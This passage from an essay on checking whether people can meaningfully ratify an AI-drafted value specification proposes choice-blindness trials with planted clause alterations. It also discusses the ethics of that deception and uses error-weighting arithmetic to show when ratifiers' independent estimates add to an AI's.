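The count needs two comparisons. The first is with how often people reject clauses that match their answers, since they object to some of those too, as they did in the online choice blindness experiment in Argentina. If participants reject 60% of the altered clauses and 10% of the faithful ones, they probably recognised about 56% of the alterations, assuming that the rest drew objections at the ordinary rate of 10%. The second is with a separate group that answers the original questions twice, with the same delay and no draft in between,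 to show how many answers would have reversed anyway.

The result will depend on how hard the alterations are to spot. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of the planted errors that looked like misspelt figures and 77% of those taken from the wrong part of a table, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules. If an organiser plants only a reversed rule on honesty, participants might score well but still miss a change in clause 5 from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Some people notice a problem and keep quiet, so participants should also have a chance at the end to pick out the clauses they think someone altered.

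The first test needs little or no deception. The organiser can truthfully tell everyone that several drafts exist, that each person will see one of them and that the result isn't binding. The second test involves telling people that a text reflects their views when it doesn't. Ethics codes in psychology generally allow this only if the research is valuable, no honest method would work and researchers explain the deception promptly afterwards. Participants should also be able to withdraw their answers.

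Participants could be partially warned by agreeing in advance to read a document that may contain deliberate errors, but they would then read it more carefully than a real ratifier would, so the test would show a best case. Even a good explanation afterwards may not undo all the effects. Some participants in the Swedish park experiment argued for views they had rejected minutes earlier, and people might keep some of those arguments. Others might stop trusting the real ratification once they learn that its organisers doctored a text.

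Planting a false clause in a binding vote would be much harder to defend, because people would give or refuse consent to something they had not seen. Organisers can avoid this by running the test on a separate sample and publishing the results before the vote.

### When the draft is beyond what people can judge

All these procedures protect people's own judgement, which may be unreliable on some questions. In Beck and colleagues' study, one of the AI's figures was correct, but participants needed to know a technical distinction in emissions accounting to recognise this, and only 21% accepted the figure. Greater independence would not have helped the others. If an AI has studied how a discount rate would affect the next two centuries, a ratifier's unaided answer of 0.5 may be little better than a guess.

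Even a poor estimate can add something if its errors are independent of the AI's. With the best possible weighting:

combined error = 1 / √(1/own error² + 1/AI's error²)

Suppose the AI's numbers typically differ by 0.1 from what people would choose after full consideration. Adding the view of one ratifier who is typically off by 0.2 reduces the error to 0.089. If the ratifier is typically off by 0.4, the error falls only to 0.097, which is hardly worth the effort. But the average answer of 100 such ratifiers would typically be off by only 0.04, provided their mistakes are independent. If everyone undervalues the future by 0.3, their average does too. If everyone has read the AI's draft before answering, they share any mistakes it led them into, and averaging can't correct those mistakes.

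The objection also applies to some clauses more than others. Carroll and colleagues make a similar distinction for pensions. They think companies should require employees to choose how much to save, because employees know their own circumstances well enough to decide. They recommend a good default for investments, which ordinary savers often choose badly. In the five-clause specification, people are probably the better judges of how much honesty matters to them when it conflicts with personal choice. The weight and the threshold seem more like the choice of investments, although they also depend on how much people care about future generations and how much risk they will tolerate.

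An organiser can find out which clauses are too difficult for people to judge by using the random-draft trial to vary one clause at a time and showing people what each version would do. If they accept 0.3 as readily as 0.7, even after seeing that 0.3 would leave a $50 million sea wall unbuilt, their approval gives no reason to choose one number over the other. Someone would then need to find other evidence for the number or leave it open.
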